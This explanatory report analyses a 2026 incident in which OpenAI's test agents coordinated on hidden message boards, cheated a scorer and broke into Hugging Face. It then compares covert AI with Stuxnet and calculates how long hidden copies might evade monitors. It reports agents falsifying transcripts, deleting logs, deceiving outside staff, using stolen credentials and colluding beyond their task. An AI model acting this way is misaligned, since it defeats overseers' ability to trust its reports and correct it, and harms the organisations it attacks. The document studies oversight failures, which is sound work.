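OpenAI's reviews of past training suggest that this began when an agent wrote a note in a shared system, often as a reminder to itself or to test the system. Another agent would find the note, infer that other agents were using the system, and ask for help there. In rare cases, this led to collaboration, which training then reinforced. The research model behind most of the July attack had also been in training while the first message board was available, so its agents may have been repeating something they had learned.

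OpenAI measured how often unauthorised communication occurred during one of the training runs that contributed to this model. According to the technical report, the overall rate stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

This is a plausible explanation, but it rests on OpenAI's own analysis, and the outside investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them for weaknesses during the same run. An agent that does this will come across more notes from other agents even if it has no tendency to collaborate. OpenAI could test its explanation by training a similar model without the team tasks and seeing whether unauthorised communication still became more serious.

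The company's technical report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between them. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) disputes this, arguing that none of these is unusual. The history of the boards supports the paper's view. Agents started one in training in May, and two more appeared within hours of each other on 8 July, after OpenAI had erased the first.

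The number of agents also matters, because it takes only one to start a board. Suppose that just one agent in 10,000 would do so. In a test with 100 agents, the chance of seeing it happen is about 1%. With 20,000 agents, it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%.

A developer could therefore run a careful small trial, see nothing wrong and then find a message board in almost every large run.

Agents may not need to start a shared board to coordinate on one. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated part of the incident in an environment where a board already existed and no rule forbade using it. A single configuration line listing the board was enough for agents to start coordinating there. However, none of the 233 agents that held an access key opened the board, so no keys were exchanged. The original board had attracted mostly stuck agents in July, and agents that are making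 progress alone may have less reason to seek out other agents.

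## Were OpenAI's agents hiding, or was nobody looking?

Between 8 and 13 July, the agents on the main message board posted about 63,000 short messages in abbreviated but readable English. They labelled the messages to appear first in a listing so that other agents would notice them. An OpenAI employee who opened the listing would also have seen them first. The same part of the package service held about 18.8 million other entries. After an initial inspection, Wijk and colleagues judged that fewer than 5% of those came from ordinary use and over 90% were related to cheating.

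Some of these agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done, so they were hiding something. It is less clear whom they were hiding it from, or whether their concealment helps explain why OpenAI took so long to notice. The first note appeared on 12 May, and OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face 69 days later, on 20 July.

### Whom the agents were trying to fool

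At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset of about 1,300 transcripts showed a clear interest in altering their own records. That count used narrow criteria, and some earlier, looser counts that included other ways of interfering with the scorer came to about 50%. The board's main coordinator was more interested than most and devoted more than 15% of its assignments to the subject.

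At least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%, contain entries that an agent falsified. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". The agent was checking whether it could falsify the record. All the other falsified entries the investigators found were also small tests and easy to spot. The investigators saw no agent use the technique to fake a whole solution.

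Many agents also wanted to remove earlier passages showing that they had seen the flag illegitimately. They edited or deleted the log files they could reach, though they usually realised that a scorer would probably read a different copy. The investigators found no agent that had changed earlier entries in the real transcript by 13 July.

The agents wrote openly about the automated scorer when they explained why they wanted to tamper with their transcripts. One considered leaving a "sanitized fake trajectory" where the scorer might collect it. A scorer with access to the whole transcript would have read this plan along with the forgery. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents overlooked this. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the agents may have learned that nothing they write there affects their score. An agent that expected people to investigate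 would have had good reason to be more careful.

OpenAI also found "little evidence" that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers. But its technical report and the outside investigation seem to conflict on whether the tampering worked. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, while the investigators found falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. These statements could both be true if the graders and monitors use a different copy, but neither report explains the difference. The tampering did not affect the scores in July because the scorer did not read transcripts, but it would matter greatly to a company that relied on a monitor reading the falsified copy.

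The agents occasionally tried to mislead people, mostly outside OpenAI. One submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as a routine diagnostic. Another requested access to a dataset using the stolen account that looked most established. A third considered keeping a technique off the board, apparently because heavy use might prompt somebody to fix the weakness it relied on. Wijk and colleagues regard these cases as rare and fairly weak. The agents reasoned much more often about evading automated security checks at both companies, but usually just to get past whatever was blocking their next step.

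AI agents have tried to deceive people as well as machines. In the British tests, according to Scientific American, the agent running on Mythos 5 researched the people who maintained a real open-source project, invented online identities and tried to pressure one of the maintainers into approving malicious code. It targeted a person because a person had to approve the code. OpenAI's agents thought they had to get past a program to earn a passing score, so they concentrated on fooling it. They might have tried to fool a human examiner too.

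### What the investigators could not rule out

Over the four days of heaviest activity, the agents progressed from adding false output to replacing a recorded action entirely. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but they acknowledge that sufficiently good tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. They think this is unlikely because the agents would have had to go from obvious tests to undetectable forgery without leaving any cases in between. That argument is reasonable for the period they studied but weaker for the following week, when the agents gained much more access to OpenAI's systems.

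The investigators' early search for deception also missed the falsified entries, which were found only through follow-up work. A later search designed to find tampering missed several cases the investigators already knew about, including one by PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main board. The true number is therefore probably higher than 96. If the search caught only half of the affected transcripts, for example, the total would be 192, or about 15% of the dataset.

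These searches relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators never caught it lying in its analysis, but they could not rule that out, and they worried that reading about collusion might make it more inclined to collude. In one case, it described the change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and that the change's own description was dishonest. The investigators asked a second copy of the model to review the episode, but it was a poor check on the first, suggesting that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound *too* concerning.

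Some of the activity left no record. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for another six, but could not trace the last one. If 1% of all the short messages were untraceable, about 630 would have come from agents outside the dataset. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be as high as 5%, or more than 3,000 messages. Agents also lost parts of their transcripts when their virtual computers reset, and some exchanged files on outside services.

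The largest gap in the evidence is the final week. The investigation covered events up to 13 July, but OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained the kind of access that would have let them edit it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents probably did not edit it, because every observed attempt to delete messages had failed and the agents had little reason to try. But the researchers had no transcripts from that week to check this.

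Two details in OpenAI's timeline for 19 July bear on concealment. The 956 secrets that the agents read that day included credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool, though OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool. At 17:11, 26 minutes before staff began stopping the test runs, programs and storage that agents had created in OpenAI's cloud systems were deleted. The timeline does not show who or what deleted them, or why. Agents often clean up after finishing a job, but an intruder would also delete these things to hide its activity.

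### The warnings before 20 July

OpenAI had several chances to notice activity that its agents did not hide, however much else they hid. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. The last column classifies each episode by how the activity escaped the overseers.

| Date | What there was to see | What followed | How it escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | The first notes in the package service | OpenAI reports no human response | Unread |
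| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the board, and agents using the internet without permission | Agents went on using the board | Misunderstood, or not passed on |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to a test run using the board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Misunderstood |
| 4–5 July | The package service crashed, and staff found that somebody had taken it over | Staff rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July | Misunderstood |
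| 8–13 July | A new board, and transcripts of the attack | The attack ran until Hugging Face ended it | Unread, with a small part falsified |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected | Unread |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of the package service's credentials | Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later | Noticed |
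| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in | Noticed |

A team at OpenAI had seen agents using the board by about 26 May, 55 days before the company made the connection. So for roughly 80% of the 69 days, at least some people at the company knew that agents had been passing messages this way, which makes it hard to blame the delay on the agents' secrecy.

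The responders on 27 June correctly identified the test, the improvised board and the agents' use of the package service to move around the network, but they apparently missed how serious this was. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service only the day before, and they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers two weeks later.

OpenAI does not explain why its staff let the run continue. One plausible reason is that the test was supposed to make agents hack. A network scan by an accounting program would alarm anyone who saw it, but in a hacking test it could look like part of the task. The other signs may also have seemed ordinary, since the company was familiar with reward hacking and its agents often exchange messages legitimately.

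Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, since agents soon replaced the board that OpenAI erased in early July. But deciding to stop it would probably have brought the matter to somebody senior. As it was, the people leading the response to the July crash did not know the board existed, although colleagues had seen it twice.

This does not fit neatly into any of the four categories. The activity was recorded, and some people read the record and described it accurately, but their knowledge did not reach those who could act on it. In the furniture firm, this would be like a clerk noticing the three split orders and never telling the manager. Better logs or a more perceptive clerk would not help if the clerk still told nobody.

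Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes OpenAI as both missing warning signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the incident the same week it published its technical report, and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents.

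The transcripts from 8 to 13 July are a more straightforward case of nobody looking. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but had mostly used it to watch employees' coding agents rather than research runs like these. A modest audit might have been enough. Suppose OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents. The 1,200 that used the board would then be 4% of them, and an audit of 75 transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one:

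1 − (1 − 0.04)^75 ≈ 95%.

Many of these transcripts are far too long for a person to read, so the auditors would have needed software to help. A simple text search later found 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board, but by then OpenAI knew what to search for.

OpenAI says that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI may well be right, since the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. But an alert only helps if the people who receive it are prepared to stop the experiment, and when the company received one on 27 June, it traced the alert to the right place and let the run continue.

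Falsified records seem to have played little or no part in this. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have been misled by an altered transcript before 20 July. About 93% of the transcripts had no known falsification, and the agents' reasoning was readable in the rest.

### Who noticed the later cases

In September 2026, outside researchers exposed the German wiki where agents had traded test answers. The agents had posted more than 10,000 messages there in May and June, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026). This activity overlapped with the first message board inside OpenAI.

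Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, was relaying an article by China's Ministry of State Security, which said the agents had exchanged advice on concealing their activities and discussed anonymity tools. If this is true, the wiki is more direct evidence of an intention to hide than most of what the investigators found on the July board. But the account is second-hand and comes from a government with an interest in criticising American AI companies, and anybody could read the page the advice was on. The agents may have wanted to avoid automated blocks, as they did in July, without thinking about human readers.

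Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported more than ten previously undisclosed sites, based on six independent investigations and data that Reuters reviewed. Reuters noted that the behaviour did not amount to hacking. One site that volunteers identified was a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Axios cautioned that most of the volunteers' finds consisted of a handful of posts, that many lacked independent confirmation, and that nobody had traced most of the new sites to a particular company.

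At that point, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki and promised a framework for disclosing similar events. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the researchers' report, told Axios that the company should have reported the wiki immediately. The public evidence does not show whether OpenAI overlooked the posts or found them and said nothing.

Outsiders also traced a group of agents in October, this time to servers run by the Chinese company Tencent. *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* (Amir, 2026) reports that the agents made more than 2,600 attempts in 11 days to get past the defences of a map service owned by Alibaba, trying to find out which gate people use at a zoo. The researchers hid a message for the agents in the text of a web page, and the agents replied.

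Udinmwen (2026) recounts in *Invisible website text made a rogue AI fleet on Tencent Cloud* that the agents even thanked the researchers, who had been misleading them. Tencent admitted to unintended browsing by agents under test and blamed third-party AI testing. Whoever was responsible for them, the agents persistently evaded a website's restrictions but made no effort to avoid the people tracking them. They answered a stranger's message, which an agent trying to stay hidden would be unlikely to do.

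In each of these cases, as at Hugging Face, people outside the responsible company either found the activity or made it public. Companies may notice what their own agents do more often than these cases suggest, because a company that catches its agents early may never publish the fact, whereas outsiders usually publish what they find. The British tests are an exception, since the institute running them reported the behaviour itself and admitted it had not anticipated anything so severe.

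### Warning shot, near-takeover or familiar story?

People who agree on most of these facts still disagree about what they mean. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", by which it means that highly capable agents have become dangerous without adequate safeguards, and that better safeguards can deal with the problem. It describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

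OpenAI is optimistic mainly because these agents lacked the protections its customers get. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave models the standard instructions and software from its coding product, and their tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell by more than 99%. A second model, which reviews risky actions in the same product, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

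These results support the view that nobody was looking, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what had gone wrong, so they do not show how well the same safeguards would work against a different kind of misbehaviour. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at this scale. If it applied evenly, an attack like the one in July, which drew in 700 agents, would still draw in about seven, and a single agent found the credentials that started that attack.

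Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, was much more alarmed. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her as writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She meant that agents had moved a long way in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not that a takeover was more than 50% likely. Another jump of the same size, she thought, could lead them to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They might then draw newer models into it and weaken the company's monitoring, and the group could end up controlling the company as it handed over more of its work to AI. Cotra expected agents to be able to set up such an operation within about six months of her essay, or by roughly the end of February 2027.

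The missed warnings are the best support for her concern. Agents that made little effort to hide from people operated for weeks inside a leading AI company, and some obtained credentials for its security tools. Agents that did try to hide might have lasted much longer. But a takeover would also require agents with different goals. Most of July's agents were trying to pass a test, and many cooperated in experiments that could end their own runs. An agent seeking a lasting foothold would need a goal that continued after its task was over. Her "halfway" claim is also hard to assess because nobody has a scale for measuring progress towards a takeover.

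In an essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the public evidence about what happened after 13 July is consistent with agents having set up hidden operations inside OpenAI, or even having copied their own weights out of the company. He doubts that they did, because he thinks the consequences would be obvious by now. So little evidence about that week is public that many different accounts would be consistent with it. OpenAI says that it removed the footholds it knew of and rebuilt the affected systems, and it brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help check its key findings.

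Newport, a computer scientist, thinks much of the alarm comes from taking the agents' words too seriously. He points to studies which found that a model's written reasoning sometimes has little to do with how it reached its answer. He also points to research suggesting that models told they are AI systems become more likely to write like science fiction about out-of-control AI, because their training data contains so much of it. He considers it close to "research malpractice" to present selected passages as evidence of a malicious plot. He thinks the models were probably repeating familiar tropes to rationalise what they had already produced.

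His original essay also implied that the agents were parts of a few ordinary swarms, like those in coding tools. After readers objected, he wrote in a correction on 1 September that the agents were many hundreds of separate processes, and that nobody had assigned them any work to share. He also wrote that the model's training in cooperation might make the communication less surprising. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more struck by it, and wrote of "a culture of emergent cooperation among AI systems".

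Newport's doubts about written reasoning are well founded, but they also weaken the conclusion that the agents were only trying to fool a scorer. OpenAI and the outside investigators both reached that conclusion largely from the agents' written reasoning. If that reasoning is a poor guide to the agents' motives, it cannot establish that conclusion, nor can it show that they were plotting against people.

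The agents' actions are firmer evidence than what they wrote. They falsified records and broke into Hugging Face. They also left tens of thousands of readable messages, which would be surprising if they were trying to avoid attention. If they were imitating science fiction, their behavior was an odd match for it. Those stories usually have machines scheming against humanity, whereas these agents spent days trying to outwit a marking program that did not exist.

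One of Newport's readers defended describing the agents as having beliefs and goals, arguing that it leads to testable predictions. On that description, if the agents had known that the scorer checked only the flag, they should have submitted it and stopped. Newport's account gives no reason to expect that. OpenAI could run the test again in a properly isolated environment, tell half the agents how the scorer works and see whether those agents still try to falsify their records.

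## What did Stuxnet do, and how far does the comparison with AI hold?

OpenAI took 69 days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in, even though the agents were leaving readable messages. Some people fear an AI system could stay hidden for years, and cite Stuxnet as a precedent. Stuxnet was a *worm*, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while the plant's operators saw normal readings.

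### The sabotage at Natanz

The plant used centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast to separate out the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. It linked them in groups of 164, called *cascades*. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues analysed the oldest known version of the worm for the security company Symantec and found that it looked for equipment arranged in just this way.

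Version 0.5 waited for the plant to run steadily, which could take about 30 days. It then closed valves in six cascades, which together held 984 centrifuges, while the operators' screens showed readings from normal operation. Later versions changed the speed of the centrifuges instead. McDonald and colleagues take this change as a sign that version 0.5 had not fully achieved its makers' goals, but they could not tell whether it had done any damage. Across all versions, Stuxnet reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges, almost a fifth of Iran's.

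Stuxnet's false readings hid the cause of the damage, but they could not hide the damage itself for long, because the centrifuges were broken whatever the screens showed. The worm's makers wanted gradual damage that engineers could not trace, to slow enrichment and bring Iran back to negotiations, according to *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests, Likely in Iran*, from the cybersecurity news site Zero Day. The site attributes the worm to the United States and Israel, as other news organisations do, though neither government has openly admitted responsibility. It reports that the makers tested the sabotage in the United States in early 2006, and that a Dutch mole installed the worm in Iran in the autumn of 2007.

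VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010. By then the worm had spread to computers outside Natanz and made some of them crash. Symantec began counting infections that July, and by the end of September it had found about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran and the rest in more than 150 other countries. Symantec considered the infections outside the target "collateral damage" from the way the worm spread, and thought the attackers had probably completed their initial attack before anyone discovered it.

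### How long each version went unnoticed

Zero Day writes that Stuxnet went undetected for three years, which is roughly the time from its installation in Iran to VirusBlokAda's report. But different versions of the worm went undetected for very different lengths of time. The table uses the earliest date each version is known to have been circulating.

| Version of Stuxnet | Earliest known date in circulation | First public report | Time unnoticed |
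|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 November 2007 | 26 February 2013 | 5 years and 3 months |
| June 2009 | 23 June 2009 | After 17 June 2010 | At least 359 days |
| March 2010 | 23 March 2010 | About 17 June 2010 | About 86 days |
| April 2010 | 26 April 2010 | About 17 June 2010 | About 52 days |

The last two rows are approximate because VirusBlokAda's report describes a feature that both 2010 versions had and the June 2009 version lacked. The company therefore found one of the 2010 versions, and researchers identified the others later. The infection dates come from the infected computers' clocks, which may have been wrong.

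Version 0.5 went unrecognised the longest by far. Its makers registered the first of its servers on 3 November 2005, so the project was under way more than seven years before *Symantec discovers 2005 US computer virus attack on Iran nuclear plants* (Arthur, 2013) reported the discovery. They programmed it to stop spreading on 4 July 2009, and nobody had recognised it by then. The first report of any version of Stuxnet came almost a year later.

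However, somebody had submitted a copy of it to a public scanning service in November 2007, which is how McDonald and colleagues can date it. The copy stayed in a collection that security researchers use for more than five years before anybody recognised what it was. Most of the transcripts from OpenAI's July tests were similarly recorded but not read.

### An older program that came to light in 2026

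In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne described another sabotage program, called fast16, which altered the results of engineering calculations. Its main components date from July and August 2005. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that the program targeted computer simulations of nuclear detonations. David Albright, a physicist who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that the evidence points to Iran's nuclear weapons programme, although he could not rule out other countries. In his view, the engineers would have seen their designs fail in simulation and wasted time and money trying to correct a problem that did not exist.

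fast16 is older than Stuxnet, but the size of the gap depends on when one thinks Stuxnet began. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) puts the gap at five years or more, which makes sense only if Stuxnet dates from about 2010, when the public learned of it. Symantec puts it at about two years, counting to when Stuxnet first became active. But Stuxnet's makers registered their first server only two months after the latest part of fast16 was built, so Zero Day is probably right to treat the two as contemporaries.

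Fast16 stayed hidden for much longer, with more than 20 years between its creation and the first public analysis. Its name appeared in 2017 in a leaked list that the US National Security Agency used to recognise other people's hacking tools. That October, somebody uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs. A SentinelOne researcher, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, noticed the copy in 2019 but could not work out what it did. Several years later, he and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, worked it out with the help of AI.

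Nobody knows whether the engineers whose work fast16 altered ever found it, but Symantec's analysis suggests that they may have noticed something. The attackers appear to have added support for an older version of the simulation software after adding support for a newer one. One explanation is that the engineers distrusted their results, blamed the newer version and went back to the older one, so the attackers targeted that version too.

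### Who compares AI with Stuxnet

*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in April 2023, responds to sceptics who think people could simply switch a dangerous computer off. Skynet is the computer system that wages open war on humanity in the Terminator films. In the essay's scenario, an AI that advises a leading AI company secretly takes over the company's rivals by installing copies of itself in their systems. People still believe the companies have separate AIs. Over some years, the AI gains control of factories, robots and weapons, and subverts the instruments experts use to understand what is happening.

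The essay argues that Stuxnet's secret damage makes it plausible that a far more capable AI could secretly alter many systems at rival companies. It also compares human experts by the end of the scenario to the technicians at Natanz, whose screens showed false readings.

But Stuxnet is much stronger evidence that attackers can falsify readings in one plant than that an AI could falsify them everywhere. Its makers had to learn the layout of a single facility and falsify one set of readings for people who had no reason to doubt them. The AI in the essay would have to keep the readings from every instrument, across rival companies and governments, consistent with each other and with what people could see for themselves. One commenter called the essay exploratory engineering, meaning a self-contained sketch that may rest on assumptions almost nobody expects to come true. Another objected that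 the last steps of the scenario become impossible if people keep control of the dangerous equipment or if some AI systems stay on their side.

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon also made the comparison in June 2026, the month before the break-in at Hugging Face. In September, Flatley (2026) used it in *Stuxnet Versus Skynet* to make a different argument, that an AI catastrophe might not require conscious machines. "Supercharged" worms like the one released against Iran might be enough.

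Flatley's argument relies on much weaker assumptions than the LessWrong essay's. A worm can do great harm without having goals or deceiving the people who built it. If so, the danger comes at least partly from whoever releases the worm, and watching AI systems for signs of disloyalty would not prevent the harm. This section tests the LessWrong essay's argument because it is about an AI that hides from its own overseers.

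### Where the comparison holds

The strongest resemblance is that both Stuxnet and some of OpenAI's agents falsified the information people used for monitoring. The agents falsified parts of their transcripts, which are their overseers' main way of monitoring them. This was crude compared with Stuxnet, which replaced a working plant's readings convincingly enough to mislead professional engineers. But both cases show that collecting more data offers no protection if the suspected software can alter it.

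People's trust in their instruments mattered as much as the falsification. Vikram Thakur, a technical director at Symantec, told Zero Day that people in 2005 still thought computers were mostly trustworthy. An engineer whose simulation failed would have suspected the design, or perhaps the simulation software, before sabotage. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in July 2026, when they rebuilt the crashed package service without realising how much their agents had been communicating through it.

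Trust is also hard to restore. Zero Day reports that Stuxnet went on harming Iran's nuclear programme after its discovery, because engineers suspected sabotage behind every glitch. An AI company could have the same trouble if it learned that some of its transcripts contained false entries but could not tell which, since it would have reason to doubt all of them.

Outsiders discovered the sabotage software, just as outsiders exposed most of the known cases involving AI agents. VirusBlokAda, which found Stuxnet, had no connection with Natanz. Chien, OMurchu and Falliere recount in *W32.Duqu* that in October 2011 a university laboratory in Budapest alerted Symantec to Duqu, a close relative of Stuxnet built for spying. SentinelOne found fast16 in a public collection of files.

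This resemblance is less reassuring than it may seem, because outsiders can find an operation only if it reaches systems they can see. The 2010 versions of Stuxnet spread around the world, and an antivirus company found one within about three months. Fast16's makers built it to spread only inside its target's network, and it remained unknown for two decades. OpenAI's agents attacked another company and posted on public websites, so outsiders could notice them. But Ajeya Cotra worries about agents that set up a lasting operation inside an AI company. If they never touched anything outside it, only the company's own staff and monitors could find them.

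### Where the comparison breaks down

The states that built Stuxnet also designed its deceptions. Symantec estimated that the project might have needed five to ten core developers for six months, as well as managers, testers and a replica of the equipment at the plant. The makers could rehearse the attack and correct their mistakes before anyone at Natanz was watching. An AI agent trying to deceive its overseers would have to work out the deception for itself, probably with no replica of their monitoring to practise on. OpenAI's agents had no such replica, and they spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist.

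Stuxnet's code was also fixed. Version 0.5 could download updates, but its makers had no detailed control over it. They designed it to work alone because the computers at Natanz were probably not connected to the internet. It could respond to a suspicious engineer only in ways its makers had foreseen. An AI agent can change its plans when something unexpected happens, which could help it avoid a new monitor. But an agent that improvises also makes mistakes nobody has tested for, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

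The distinction between a state's weapon and a wayward AI may not last. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that states have strong reasons to build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks by themselves. A small country might want one as a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate even if an enemy had destroyed its government. Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence in 2025 that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent like this. Such an agent could be as carefully prepared as Stuxnet and also able to adapt, and it might eventually use its ability to hide from the state's enemies to hide from the state itself.

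Dubber and Lazar consider such an agent more dangerous than a rogue drone because a drone runs out of fuel and ammunition, while software can copy itself without either. That is true of Stuxnet, which was about half a megabyte and could sit on an ordinary office computer. But an AI model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte, or two million times as much space. Running it would require specialised chips that somebody has to buy, power and cool. A large model therefore depends on computing power much as a drone depends on fuel, and its use shows up in electricity readings and invoices.

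This makes it hard for a large model to hide on other people's computers, but does little to expose one running where it is supposed to be. OpenAI's agents did not need to steal computing power to coordinate, because the company was already paying for it. If a company runs 30,000 agents, ten more would add about 0.03% to its computing use, which nobody would notice on a bill. If ten of the authorised agents worked on something else instead, they would add nothing. A smaller model would also be easier to hide, though it would probably be less capable of a complicated deception.

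Unlike Stuxnet, AI agents also often leave reasoning that people can read. Symantec's researchers spent months working out from the code what Stuxnet was for, and a specialist could not work out fast16 for years. An OpenAI employee who opened the right transcript in July could have read an agent's plan in English. How far overseers can rely on that reasoning is a large and separate question, but it gives them a kind of evidence that the engineers at Natanz never had.

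### How long could something stay hidden?

A simple calculation shows how secrecy depends on time and on the number of copies. Suppose that each copy of a program has the same chance *p* of being discovered on any given day, that the copies' risks are independent, and that finding one copy exposes them all. The chance that *N* copies stay hidden for *t* days is then

(1 − *p*)^(*N* × *t*).

If a single copy of a program has a 0.1% chance of being discovered each day, its chance of remaining hidden for five years (1,826 days) is 0.999^1,826, or about 16%. It is more likely than not to be discovered within two years, but it would not be surprising if it lasted for five.

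At the same daily risk, the chance of lasting twenty years is only about 1 in 1,500. Fast16 did last that long. It could be the one survivor of some 1,500 similar programs, but it is much more likely that its daily risk was lower. At 0.01% a day, the chance of lasting twenty years is 48%. The risk probably also fell over time. Fast16 does not run on Windows 7 or later, so there would have been fewer chances to catch it running as its targets replaced their computers.

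Now suppose that there are a thousand copies, each with a daily risk of only 0.001%. One such copy on its own would have a 98% chance of staying hidden for five years. But the chance that somebody finds at least one of the thousand on a given day is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 1%.

Over a year, the chance of discovery rises to 97%. The chance that all thousand copies stay hidden for five years is about 1 in 85 million. Although each copy is a hundred times harder to find than the single program in the first example, the group is ten times easier to find because it has a thousand copies.

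| Copies | Daily risk for each copy | Chance of staying hidden for one year | Chance of staying hidden for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 69% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 99.6% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 2.6% | 1 in 85 million |

Spreading therefore makes a program harder to keep secret, because every copy is another chance for something to go wrong in front of someone who might investigate. A program that starts with one copy and doubles every month would have 1,024 copies in its eleventh month. If each copy had a 0.001% chance of being discovered each day, the program would probably be discovered within a year, whereas a single copy that never spread would have a 50% chance of staying undiscovered for 190 years.

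Stuxnet's history fits this pattern. Version 0.5 had only one way of spreading, and it lasted for years. Later versions had several, and the March 2010 version alone accounts for 69% of the roughly 12,000 infections that Symantec traced to their origin. Each copy seems to have been very hard to notice. Nobody knows how many computers were infected that spring, but if the average was 10,000 over the 86 days between the March version's release and VirusBlokAda's report, that version had 860,000 computer-days of exposure. One discovery in that time is a daily risk of about 0.0001% per copy. A single discovery can't support a precise estimate, but this one suggests that Stuxnet was discovered because there were so many copies, not because any one of them was conspicuous.

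The makers presumably accepted this risk because they could not directly reach the computers that controlled the centrifuges. Symantec thought that Stuxnet might have had to copy itself to find them. An AI system trying to gain more computing power or influence would face a similar trade-off between reach and secrecy. If its copies also had to coordinate, their messages would add to the risk. Stuxnet's copies needed to exchange little except updates, whereas OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of messages on their board.

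At the same daily risk of 0.001%, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would lead to about 3,000 discoveries a day. But his scenario does not depend on hiding that many copies. Most could do ordinary work in full view and conceal only what they intended to do later. The calculation applies only to copies doing something an overseer could catch, so a very large group could face little risk while it waits.

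Discovery also has to come in time, and an AI system that works quickly may not need to hide for long. Stuxnet needed years of secrecy because it did its damage slowly. OpenAI's agents spread from one Hugging Face server to several computing clusters in under 13 hours. If the risk of discovery is 1% a day, discovery is nearly certain within a year or so, but the chance of it happening within 13 hours is only about 0.5%.

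### The cases nobody has found

The daily risks in these examples are invented, and researchers cannot estimate the real ones from past cases. They can measure how long Stuxnet and fast16 stayed hidden only because somebody found them. Any average leaves out programs that are still hidden, which may have lasted longest.

The bias can be large. Suppose that governments released 20 programs in 2005, each with a 0.01% daily chance of discovery. Twenty years later, about ten would have been discovered, after an average of nearly nine years. A historian who knew only about those ten would conclude that such programs stay hidden for about nine years. The average for all 20 would be about 27 years, because the rest would stay hidden for more than 20.

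AI agents that can work unaided for days are so new that none could have been hiding for five years, and the known cases were discovered within weeks or months. This could mean that AI agents are bad at hiding, or that the ones that are good at it haven't been found yet. Because some cases may be undetected, the *base rate*, the share of AI systems that act covertly at all, is also unknown.

### When every monitor misses the same thing

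The calculation for a thousand copies assumed that each one runs a separate risk of being found. If all the monitors have the same blind spot, a thousand copies may be no easier to find than one.

Fast16 shows how this can happen. An engineer who doubted a result could have repeated the calculation on another computer, which normally helps to catch errors. But fast16 spread to the other computers on the network, so the second computer would probably have given the same wrong answer. SentinelOne points out that this made an independent result less likely to expose the sabotage, so spreading helped to keep fast16 secret. The antivirus programs on VirusTotal also shared a weakness. Nearly a decade after somebody uploaded fast16's main component, only one of them flagged it as malicious, and with limited confidence.

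To see the effect on the numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that every monitor is blind to what a thousand hidden copies are doing. Otherwise, the copies face the same 1% daily risk as before. The chance that they stay hidden for a year is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.026 ≈ 12%,

compared with 2.6% if no common blind spot is possible. The difference over five years is enormous. The chance falls from 12% to 10% and stays there, when the simple calculation gave 1 in 85 million. Adding more monitors of the same kind would not help, nor would waiting longer.

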